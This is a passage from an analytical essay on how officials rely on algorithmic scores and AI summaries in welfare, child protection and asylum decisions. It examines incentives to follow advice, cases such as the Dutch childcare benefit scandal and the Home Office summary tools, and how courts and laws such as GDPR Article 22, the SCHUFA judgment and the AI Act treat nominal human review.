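Agencies often ask officials to justify departing from the advice but not following it, as in Kentucky's bail hearings and for the top risk band in Allegheny County. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides were no better than random, so an agency has grounds for making officials think before they depart from the advice. But officials may also follow bad advice without thinking about it, and under these rules they don't have to explain why they agreed.

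Blame can be just as lopsided. Suppose an official cares only about staying out of trouble and believes there is a probability p that the advice is wrong. Let B be the blame for departing from advice that turns out to be right, b the blame for following advice that turns out to be wrong, and w the effort of writing down reasons. Departing costs the official w + (1 − p) × B on average, and following costs p × b. Departing is cheaper when

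p > (B + w) / (B + b)

If an official would be blamed equally for wrongly departing from the advice and for wrongly following it, and need not give reasons, the official departs whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that the blame for wrongly departing (B) is 8, the blame for wrongly following (b) is 2, and the effort of giving reasons (w) is 1, all in the same units. The official then departs only when more than 90 percent sure that the advice is wrong. If the form for giving reasons takes twice as long to fill in, the threshold reaches 100 percent and the official never departs, even when the advice is obviously wrong.

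Few officials are that cynical. Suppose this one also minds harming the person affected, and this adds 20 to the weight they give each mistake. The threshold then falls from 90 to 58 percent. Professional conscience can therefore make up for bad incentives, but only while it is strong relative to them.

B and b also depend on what the software recommends. In Kentucky, its recommendations made it safer for judges to be lenient by protecting their reputations, but at a child protection hotline the blame would fall mainly on someone who closes a high-scoring report.

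Performance monitoring can have a similar effect even when nobody mentions blame. If a manager treats more than 5 overrides per 100 cases as a sign of poor work, and the software is wrong in 10 of those cases, even staff who spot every error must follow bad advice at least five times to stay within the limit. A daily target for closed files is less crude, but it still penalises anyone who takes time to check the advice.

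The evidence on monitoring is weaker than the evidence on time. Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how far Allegheny County's staff relied on the score, but the staff's accounts don't let us separate the effect of monitoring from that of the default. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years observing another agency. Caseworkers there had to collect information for the algorithms and then do what Saxena and Guha call repair work, fixing the procedures and decisions that the tools had disrupted, under the same deadlines as before. A count of closed files could easily leave out this extra work.

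### High-risk files with no explanation

Even an official who has enough time to check a recommendation needs information to check it against. The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, began using a risk classification model in 2013. The model scored applications, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

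An official who isn't told why a case was flagged can't tell whether the flag is sensible. If the reason were a claim for more hours than the nursery is open, the official could ring the nursery, and if it were the parent's nationality, the official might see that there was nothing to investigate. The Dutch model did use Dutch citizenship as an indicator, and in July 2020 the country's data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory.

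When staff aren't told why a family was flagged, they also tend to search for anything wrong. Suppose 30 percent of families have made some small mistake in their paperwork, such as a missing signature. Staff who check 1,000 flagged families will find about 300 with mistakes, even if the software picked the families at random. Those 300 mistakes will look to them like a good reason to trust the score. The only way to find out whether the score works is to check some unflagged families too.

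When parents in the Netherlands made small mistakes and could not account for part of a benefit, officials demanded all of it back. Thousands of families went into debt, and some lost their children to foster care. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The report criticised the tax authority and ministers, parliament for passing such a harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding its strict application. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to the people affected, and warned that it could happen again.

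The model selected applications for review, but the all-or-nothing repayments came from the law and from how officials and judges interpreted it. Many parents came under suspicion without the model, because investigators suspected the childcare agency they used. The inquiries therefore do not support blaming the algorithm alone for ruining these families. Its selections exposed particular people to a ruthless procedure, and the officials who carried it out did not know why those people had been selected.

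Explanations did little for the police officers in the experiments described earlier, which tested whether an explanation makes someone a better judge of advice. In the Netherlands, explanations might have been more useful for revealing a problem across cases. Hundreds of reviewers who kept seeing "not a Dutch citizen" on the screen could have complained about it.

### Choosing whom to check

Agencies tend to describe case-selection models as support because a person decides what happens afterwards. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that helps choose which claims staff should review under Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's assurance that staff will make all decisions, and researchers' warnings that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

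The reviews are called Targeted Case Reviews. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that they check whether people are getting the correct amount, and that a claim at risk of being wrong may involve an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud. A month before the news of the test, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, because a case review is separate from a fraud investigation. But the word "directly" matters, because the department lists the reviews among its measures against fraud in the same answer.

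Being selected for review already affects a claimant. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) concerns a woman who says that repeated reviews of her claim destroyed her life, and that the department carried them out although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. She may well have been selected without any model, since the reviews began before the test. Her account is evidence of how a review can affect someone, whether a person or a model selects the claim.

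Selection used to affect claimants even more immediately. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that the department once suspended claims flagged by its fraud detection software while officials looked into them, leaving claimants with no money coming in before any official had found anything wrong. Neil Couling, a senior civil servant, told a committee of MPs that the department had stopped doing this routinely after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. This change probably mattered more to claimants than a modest improvement in the model would have.

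The best defence of these models is that the department has to choose somebody to review. It already uses a model to check requests for advances, which are early payments that new claimants later repay. Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* reproduces the department's statement that this model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. Suppose the new model did as well, and that 10 percent of claims contain a serious error. To find 300 such claims by picking at random, staff would have to review 3,000 claims, of which 2,700 would be correct. With the model, they would review 1,000, of which 700 would be correct.

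That gain depends on the department doing fewer reviews. If it still does 3,000, the reviews will find 900 errors, which is good for the public finances, but 2,100 people with correct claims will still face a review. They will be selected because their records resemble those of earlier claimants with errors, and no longer at random. Unless the model takes account of past reviews that found nothing, it may select the same people again.

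### When software summarises the file

The officials in all these examples could at least read the file themselves. Language models can now summarize the file, and an official with too little time may rely on the summary instead.

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two such tools. One summarises claimants' interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other searches official information about conditions in the claimant's country and summarises what it finds. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both. In the summary pilot, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool, and a comparison group logged 95 without it.

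Caseworkers with a summary spent 23 minutes (32 percent) less reviewing each transcript, which implies roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case, about 25 of them while caseworkers were writing the decision. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions, and a similar proportion passed in both groups. In interviews, no caseworker thought the summary had influenced a decision.

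This last finding is weak, because only 11 people gave interviews and they could not report an influence they did not notice. The result on decision quality also has a problem, because specialists read all the summaries before caseworkers saw them and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or had information missing. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a careful human check, which was no longer in place once the Home Office gave the tool to every asylum caseworker in April 2026.

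*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tools suspended, draws on ministers' letters and freedom of information requests to describe what happened after the pilot. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. The results, reported in Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, look considerably worse than the pilot's.

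| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203, about 0.3% by Open Rights Group's estimate |
| Failed the first check | 9% | 22% |
| Failed a second check as well | No second check reported | 30 of 56, or 15% of the sample |
| What caseworkers received | Only summaries that had passed | Mostly summaries that nobody had checked |

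The two failure rates are not strictly comparable. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's explanation that a summary now fails if specialists judge it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low mark for factual consistency. They also mark whether it left out the most important facts, but a low mark for that can't fail a summary by itself, whereas the pilot counted missing information as a fault. The newer standard is laxer on omissions, which makes the rise from 9 percent more worrying, unless the specialists have become stricter about accuracy or chose doubtful summaries to check.

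Ministers say that the summary doesn't replace any of the evidence. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead. That slightly overstates the case, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read 50 pages faster without skipping any. But the caseworkers' own logs don't show whether they read faster or read less, and 23 minutes is a lot of time to save just by knowing the outline first.

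Caseworkers who suspected an error would also have trouble tracing it, because the pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Claimants could spot omissions more easily than anyone, but according to Illingworth they cannot see the summary, although they can correct the interview record. The department does not specifically tell them that it has used AI.

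The borders inspectorate had already found that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability, as Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) notes. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly asylum decisions have fallen by about 42 percent since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025. Many things besides the tool could explain the fall, but it seems at odds with the promised savings.

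A summary affects a decision differently from a score, because it determines which facts the official reads. In a hypothetical interview, a claimant says that the police held her for two days and let her go when her uncle paid a bribe. The software writes, "The claimant was detained for two days and released without charge." That may be true, but a reader will probably conclude that the police had lost interest in her, and the bribe suggests they had not.

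If the software also drafted the reasons, the next sentence might be, "As the authorities released her without charge, she is not at risk on return and the claim should be refused." That sentence combines an inference about why the police released her, a prediction about what they will do next, a recommendation and a justification. The social worker in the neglect case could see "two earlier reports", "17" and "Investigate" separately, and could accept one while doubting another. Here the caseworker receives a fluent paragraph, ready to sign, and has to separate its claims before assessing each one.

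The Home Office's two tools cover interview records and country information and leave the reasoning to caseworkers. Requiring written reasons is a useful safeguard because a person has to think in order to write them. An agency would weaken that safeguard if its software supplied the reasons for agreeing while officials still had to write their own reasons for disagreeing. Only disagreeing would then take the effort w in the earlier formula, and a reader of the file could no longer tell which decisions anyone had thought about.

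### Bovens and Zouridis's system designers

The best-known account of how power shifts away from front-line officials is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), in which the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis describe three kinds of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and have considerable freedom in deciding their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still decide, but they use fixed templates and decision trees on a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles nearly every case, and discretion lies with the people who design it and turn the law into code.

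Bovens and Zouridis drew on the Dutch agencies that pay student grants and collect traffic fines, and their account suits this work well. Once a camera has recorded a car's speed and number plate, officials have little left to judge, and whoever decides how the system treats borderline readings has decided thousands of cases. It is less clear that their account suits a hotline or a courtroom, where much of what matters is never recorded in a database.

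Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, reviewed 21 studies, published between 2020 and 2025, of agencies that had introduced automated systems. They found that officials lost the most discretion in employment services, where much of the work was already standardised, and kept the most in policing. Officials in welfare, administration and the courts were in between. This is useful evidence against the idea that all agencies follow a single path from street-level to system-level bureaucracy, but the comparison between sectors is shaky because thirteen of the studies concern welfare and health, four concern employment services, and only one concerns the police.

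In Poland, some offices treated the computer as the final authority, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment. AlgorithmWatch concludes that the system never became the central tool for sorting people that its creators wanted, which counts against Bovens and Zouridis. But all the offices worked with the same 24 pieces of data and the same three profiles, which supports their argument. Clerks could refuse a profile for one person, at some risk to themselves, but could not add an answer to the list or change the points an answer carried.

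The evidence that staff keep discretion mostly concerns individual cases, while the power Bovens and Zouridis describe is mostly power to set the terms on which staff decide those cases. Both can be extensive in the same agency. Allegheny County's screeners disregarded scores that conflicted with what they knew about a family, but they had no say in choosing removal as the outcome to predict or in which reports the default would cover. The caseworkers Saxena and Guha studied also used plenty of judgement, some of it to repair problems the tools had caused.

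Designers' choices are also harder for outsiders to see than a clerk's. In a dispute with Poland's labour ministry, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to go to court before it could publish the interview questions and scoring rules. Some unemployed people then used the rules to get a better profile, as the ministry might have feared, but others could understand for the first time how the system had classified them. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law what data the profiling used, instead of leaving this to the government. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

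## Where the law says the decision was taken

Poland's job centre clerks left the computer's profile unchanged in about 99 cases out of 100, but officially a clerk had accepted each one. Courts in different countries would disagree about who made those decisions. This matters because several laws give people extra rights, such as having a person review the case, only when a machine made the decision.

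### A credit score that counted as a decision

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

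The word "solely", read literally, makes the article easy to avoid, because an agency could pay a clerk to press a button after each calculation. Europe's data protection authorities address this in their joint guidelines on Article 22, which state that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. But guidelines do not bind courts, and *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the EU's Court of Justice did not interpret the article until December 2023.

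The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

The Court rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The Court applied these conditions to the score rather than to the lender's refusal. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. A computer had produced the score unaided, so it was solely automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost every case where the score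 is too low. A score is therefore an automated decision when the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

On this reading, the question is how much the score influenced the bank employee, so it no longer matters that the employee signed the refusal. The Court worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA could have said that it only prepared decisions, and the bank could have said that a person took them. OQ would also have been unable to get an explanation of the logic behind the score, because SCHUFA would not have owed one and the bank would not have known how the score was produced.

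The judgment does not define "draws strongly". Refusal in almost every case is apparently enough, but the Court gave no figure for less extreme cases. A refusal rate is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 90 of them without the score, because they had no income, the score changed five decisions, but if it would have refused only 20, the score changed 75. The Court's finding that the bank refused almost every such applicant is compatible with both. A count of overrides has the same weakness.

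SCHUFA and the bank were also separate organisations. When one public agency both calculates a score and acts on it, the person can demand the explanation from that agency, so this part of the Court's reasoning carries less weight. The judgment allows scores only when one of the exceptions applies, but a government can create an exception by passing a law. The law firm Michalsons reports that the Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden for the judges there to decide whether German law already contained one.

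At least one regulator saw that the reasoning might extend beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner responded on the day of the judgment by comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people.

### Software that narrows the choice

OQ's loan application involved one score and one refusal, but public agencies often pass a case through more stages. Binns and Veale had already described the difficulties of applying Article 22 to such systems in *Is that your final decision?* (2021), and they doubted that courts could find a reading that was clear, fair and consistent.

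A process can involve a lot of human work overall but none on some people's cases. For example, a benefits office might receive 1,000 claims and use software that pays 700, refuses 50 and sends the other 250 to officials, who spend an hour on each. Staff would then spend 250 hours on claims, but no official would consider the 50 that the software refused. Binns and Veale point out that Article 22 does not make clear whether to judge the system as a whole or each person's treatment. Judging each person's treatment seems correct, because the article gives the right to individuals.

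An early stage can also rule out outcomes before an official sees the case. If software picks 20 of 200 applicants for a training course and an official chooses 10 of those 20, the official may choose thoughtfully and freely, but only after the software has dropped the other 180. Poland's profiles also worked this way.

Deciding when an early stage affects someone significantly is harder still. A fraud flag that suspends someone's Universal Credit, as flags in the UK once did, almost certainly does. One that only puts the claim in a queue for checking may not, if the check finds nothing. Binns and Veale ask whether the legal test should depend on what a stage could do to people or only on what it did to the person in question. If only the actual effect counts, the agency cannot know, at the time it runs the software, whether it is taking a decision covered by Article 22.

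The SCHUFA judgment partly resolves this by confirming that an early stage can be the decision. It doesn't help much when a stage decides the outcome for some people and hardly affects others.

### Austria's job-seeker score

Two weeks after the Court delivered the judgment, Austria's courts had to apply it to a public agency. The country's employment service, the AMS, had been developing a score for jobseekers since 2016. The system's name, Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), means roughly "assistance system for job prospects". *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, describes how the system worked.

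AMAS estimated a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a set number of days within a set period. It used age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, work history, the regional job market and how long the person's current case with the AMS had been open. It then put people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. "High" meant at least a 66 percent chance of three months' work within the next seven months, and "low" meant less than a 25 percent chance of six months' work within two years (Allhutter et al., *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, 2020). Everyone else was in the medium group, where the AMS meant to concentrate its expensive help.

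The AMS had published one version of the formula, a logistic regression like Douglas County's. Being a woman took 0.14 off the total, and caring duties, which counted only for women, took off another 0.15. A man with a 66 percent chance would have a total of 0.66. An otherwise identical woman with children would have a total of 0.66 − 0.29 = 0.37, or a chance of 59 percent, which would put her in the middle group instead of the top one. She might benefit, since the AMS planned to give the middle group the most help. But a similar deduction near the lower threshold would move a woman from the middle group into the bottom one, where the AMS planned to spend less.

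AMAS took no account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing. Advisers were supposed to fill that gap by using the score as a starting point for a conversation. If the adviser and the jobseeker disagreed about the jobseeker's chances, the adviser had to record this in the support agreement. Internal guidelines left the final choice of group to the adviser.

The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from that date unless the AMS could show a proper legal basis. The authority argued that a law would have to mention profiling explicitly. It also thought that AMAS fell under Article 22. The advisers' final say rested on internal instructions that outsiders could not enforce. The authority later added that shorter appointments might lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

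The AMS challenged the ban, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, which ranks below the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lifted it. The court thought the guidelines were clear enough because they told advisers to discuss the score and then decide for themselves. If some advisers copied the score anyway, the court considered that a matter of how well the AMS supervised its staff, not of whether AMAS was lawful. This reasoning leaves out the length of an appointment, which may determine whether an adviser can do what the guidelines require.

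The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the AMS that existing employment law allowed the service to use these data to assess people's prospects. It followed the SCHUFA judgment closely on Article 22. The advisers' final say could not by itself stop the score from being an automated decision, because the banks in SCHUFA had also had the final say on loans. Training and guidelines might show that advisers would not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else advisers would consider or how much weight they would give it, so it had to hear the case again. If the score proved decisive, the AMS would need a law that specifically allowed this, and the employment statute had no such provision.

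The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS for the second time on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court confirmed advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the score. The court therefore concluded that AMAS was not a prohibited automated decision. It did not allow a further ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

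Going by that summary, the ruling is hard to reconcile with the one from 2023, because the higher court had called authority to override insufficient. The additional information is a better argument, since an adviser who knows about a jobseeker's debts has something to weigh against the score. But Poland's clerks also interviewed people first, and they hardly ever used their power to override. Austria's advisers might have used it more often, but no court could check because the AMS never made the system compulsory.

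VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMAS project is over for good and that the AMS had had to delete all the data connected with it. The system therefore could not stay in use, although Eurofound writes that the ruling supports its continued use.

### Reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working paper from February. The present article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, whereas the new one would allow organisations to take such decisions only on the grounds of contract, law or consent. It would also let an organisation rely on a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely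 automated means". A bank could then automate its loan decisions even if its staff could make them.

Public agencies would gain less from this than banks, because agencies seldom deal with people by contract and would still need a law authorising the decision. Replacing a right with a conditional permission would also change little, since the Court of Justice had already read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and "only where" has much the same effect. A future court might still interpret the new wording more favourably to organisations, because it is framed as a rule about what they may do. The proposal keeps the word "solely" and doesn't define "decision", so it would not settle how heavily an official may rely on a score.

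The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Article 22 changes only if the Council and the European Parliament approve the same text. Austria's data protection authority predicted in its *DSB Newsletter* (2025) that this would take at least two to three years, because the package goes well beyond the technical corrections usual in an omnibus law.

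### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's purpose, so an official's signature matters less. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping to examine asylum applications. The main duties for these stand-alone systems, which are not part of a product such as a medical device, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of 2 August 2026.

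A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it performs only a preparatory task for a human assessment. Examples in the Act's introductory text include software that indexes and searches files or translates documents. The provider judges whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasons and register the system.

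A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption, which rules out AMAS and risk scores like the 17 in the neglect case. Summaries are a less clear case. A provider could present an asylum summary as mere preparation, but a summary that omits a bribe may affect the outcome more than a score would.

A German bill on the use of AI in migration offices, *Drucksache 452/26* (2026), similarly treats automated procedures as preparation for a decision. According to its explanatory text, they will neither replace the legal assessment nor shape decisions in a binding way, but will help staff check for contradictory, incomplete or unusual statements. "Binding" is a weak test, since SCHUFA's scores did not bind any bank. A caseworker who reads that an applicant's account contains a contradiction may well find it harder to believe the applicant, even though they remain free to do so.

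Where a system does count as high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires its provider to design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system recommends decisions. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so an agency could train a clerk about automation bias and still assign them 60 files to review in an afternoon.

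Article 86 may be more useful to the person affected. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a listed high-risk system's output can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is not limited to decisions based solely on that output, so it still applies when an official signs the decision. However, it is only a right to an explanation and does not oblige anyone to decide the case again.

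### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK has replaced Article 22 of its inherited version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. To make one, an organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Other automated decisions no longer need a special justification, but Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant ones. People must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations,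 including on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

"Meaningful" is a better word than "solely" because the test then depends on what the person did. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" also matters, because involvement elsewhere in the process is not enough. A Polish clerk spent a whole interview collecting answers for the computer, but if the clerk then accepted the profile without considering it, a UK court ought to say that no human had a meaningful part in the decision. Douglas County's teams would easily meet this test, since they reached their own view before they saw the score.

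The Information Commissioner, who enforces these rules, has issued draft guidance on the new test. Under the Commissioner's earlier guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider all the available data, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Guidance of this kind helps an honest agency, but ministers could use their power under Article 22D to override it, for example by declaring that a certain kind of quick check is meaningful enough.

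Under UK law, a decision is not solely automated if an official was meaningfully involved, even if the official gave the machine's advice great weight. The SCHUFA judgment differs because a score can itself count as the decision if the official drew strongly enough on it, however conscientious the official was. The judgment came after Brexit, so UK courts may take it into account but need not follow it.

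### A duty to ask about the machine

People whose cases get meaningful human attention therefore fall outside Article 22C, however much the software influenced the result. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of English public law can protect them. The rule comes from a dispute about grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective schools, but it had little time to choose the pupils and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous council's scheme for comprehensive schools.

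The House of Lords held in 1976 that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had then taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without the teachers.

Huq applies this to officials who rely on AI. When an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it must inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. A county that investigates families because of a score of 17 would have to find out how well the model works for families like these, and a supervisor's signature would not be enough.

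The duty is weak as courts now apply it. The authority decides how much to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough where AI contributes a lot to a decision, and suggests stricter review where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because a rational decision depends more on information about a system's reliability when the authority relies more on that system. He also cites a 2019 judgment that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

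Huq's argument is persuasive as a reading of the principle, but no court has yet had to apply the principle to a difficult case, such as one about the Home Office's asylum summaries. A claimant's lawyer could argue that no reasonable department would rely on the summaries after so many had failed its own checks. The department would answer that caseworkers must read all the evidence anyway, and the court would then have to find out whether they do.

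The duty may have more effect before a case reaches court. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's advice to councils, cites the Tameside case and warns about authorities that cannot explain the source or quality of their key inputs. A council that takes this advice seriously will question the supplier before it buys the system.

### Courts in Australia, Wisconsin and South Africa

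In one case, Australia's Federal Court asked whether there had been any decision at all. In 2014 a taxpayer called Pintarich received a letter from the tax office saying he could settle his debt with a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office later demanded further interest and said the letter had been a mistake. An officer had entered details into a template system, which generated the text.

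The court ruled against Pintarich in 2018, by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. No officer had concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that complex decisions made without human thought were quickly becoming ordinary and that the law had to adapt.

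Under Article 22 the lack of a human gives a person additional rights, but for Pintarich it meant he could not hold the tax office to its own letter. Under the majority's test, if a clerk signs a refusal of benefits without thinking about it, there may have been no mental process and so no decision. The claimant could perhaps insist that the agency still had to decide the claim, but might equally have nothing to appeal against. Some Australian statutes, including those on migration and social security, avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the official's decision.

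In the best-known American case, the judge did think about the sentence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned that COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, rated him high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, and that a score based on data about groups denied him an individualized sentence.

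The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the score must carry warnings, for instance that the score describes groups and that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors.

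This resembles the SCHUFA test, since both courts ask how much the score mattered. The Court of Justice relied on what banks generally did with low scores, while the Wisconsin court relied on the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That statement may be true, but people are not good at identifying what influenced them, and the studies in Kentucky and Virginia found effects of scores and recommendations that no single judge's reasons would have revealed.

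South Africa's High Court protected applicants for a social grant without deciding whether a human or a machine had rejected them. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (legal scholar Mark Gaffley, Wits University, 2026) describes the case. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month to people with no income and no other grant. Rules from April 2022 allowed only online applications, and in many cases made the result of automated checks on bank accounts and government databases final. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group, but by 2022 the number receiving the grant had fallen from 16 million to 5.6 million.

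One check treated any bank deposit as a sign of income, although the money might be a loan or belong to someone else. This was a bad inference about the present, not a prediction. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. It found that the online-only process affected applicants' rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for a hearing in August 2026.

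Requiring an official to sign the decisions would have made little difference to these applicants. If the rules count a deposit as income, a careful official must reject the same people as the software. If the case had depended on human involvement, the government could have resolved it by hiring people to confirm the software's results.

### A human in name

Suppose a benefits official accepts the word "Refuse" after ten seconds, without opening the file. The laws and cases above lead to different results.

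| Law or case | What a court or regulator would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | Did the official draw strongly on the output? | The output is the decision, and unlawful without an exception |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Is the system on the high-risk list and not exempt? | The signature changes nothing |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Was the official's involvement meaningful? | Safeguards apply |
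| Tameside duty, on Huq's argument | Did the authority find out enough about the system? | Possibly unlawful, whoever decided |
| Pintarich | Did anyone reach a conclusion? | Possibly no decision at all |
| Loomis | Do independent reasons support the outcome? | Unlawful only if the official cannot give any |

Most of these results are reasonable, but each one assumes that somebody can prove the official spent ten seconds on the case. On paper, the agency has a named official, a guideline requiring that official to think, and a signature. Austria's Federal Administrative Court twice accepted that AMAS fell outside Article 22 because advisers had the authority to depart from the score, although the court had no record of how they would have used that authority day to day.

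The rules also give agencies a reason to involve a human in name only. Suppose a UK agency makes 100,000 significant decisions a year. If it automates them openly and 5 percent of people ask for human intervention, at half an hour each, the reviews take 2,500 hours. If an official instead spends ten minutes on every case before deciding, which might count as meaningful involvement, the work takes about 16,700 hours. If the official just clicks "accept" after ten seconds, all 100,000 cases take fewer than 280 hours. This last arrangement takes the least staff time, and as long as nobody looks into it, the agency can also leave out the safeguards. It is unlawful, but a claimant who is refused, and so has the strongest reason to complain, sees an official's name on the letter and cannot tell how long that person spent on the claim.

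## Who is responsible when an official follows the recommendation

A claimant who finds an official's name on a refusal letter will probably hold that official responsible. A court may agree that the official made the decision, but it could still be unfair to blame someone who had a few minutes to review the file and no say in choosing the software. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about who should answer for the decision instead, partly because they use "responsible" in several senses.

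### Four senses and one stopped benefit

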